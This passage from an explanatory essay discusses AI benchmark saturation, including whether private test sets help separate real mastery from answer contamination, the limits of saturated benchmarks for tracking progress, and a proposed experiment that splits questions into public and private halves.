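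Even if a private test saturates as fast as a public one, secrecy can still be valuable because it affects how readers should interpret a high score. Models that reach 98% on a public test may have mastered the task or seen the answers. On a well-protected private test, mastery is the more likely explanation. The saturation index doesn't distinguish between mastery and having seen the answers, so the study can't show whether secrecy makes scores more accurate.

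A saturated benchmark also can't show how fast reasoning is improving. Once the top models are bunched together, its scores are little help in measuring how much better the next one is, and switching to a harder benchmark interrupts the record of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, note the same problem at the bottom, where a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. They say most benchmarks saturate too quickly for studying long-run trends, and they use a statistical framework to join many of them together. MathArena's method of linking contests uses the same idea.

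Akhtar and colleagues recommend publishing the uncertainty in scores, reporting separate results for different skills, and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a test. All three would help readers tell real progress from noise. They also recommend adding new questions regularly, but their data give mixed support for this. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both do so, and both were highly saturated. New questions can prevent memorisation, but the test will still saturate if they are no harder than the old ones.

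A benchmark builder could test the effect of secrecy directly by writing 2,000 questions, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. The two halves would have the same age, authors and difficulty, so if models reached the ceiling sooner on the public half, publication would be the likely cause. If models reached the ceiling on both halves at the same time, they might have mastered the task, or practice on the published questions might have raised their scores on the private ones too. A separate test of the same skill in a different style would help distinguish these explanations.
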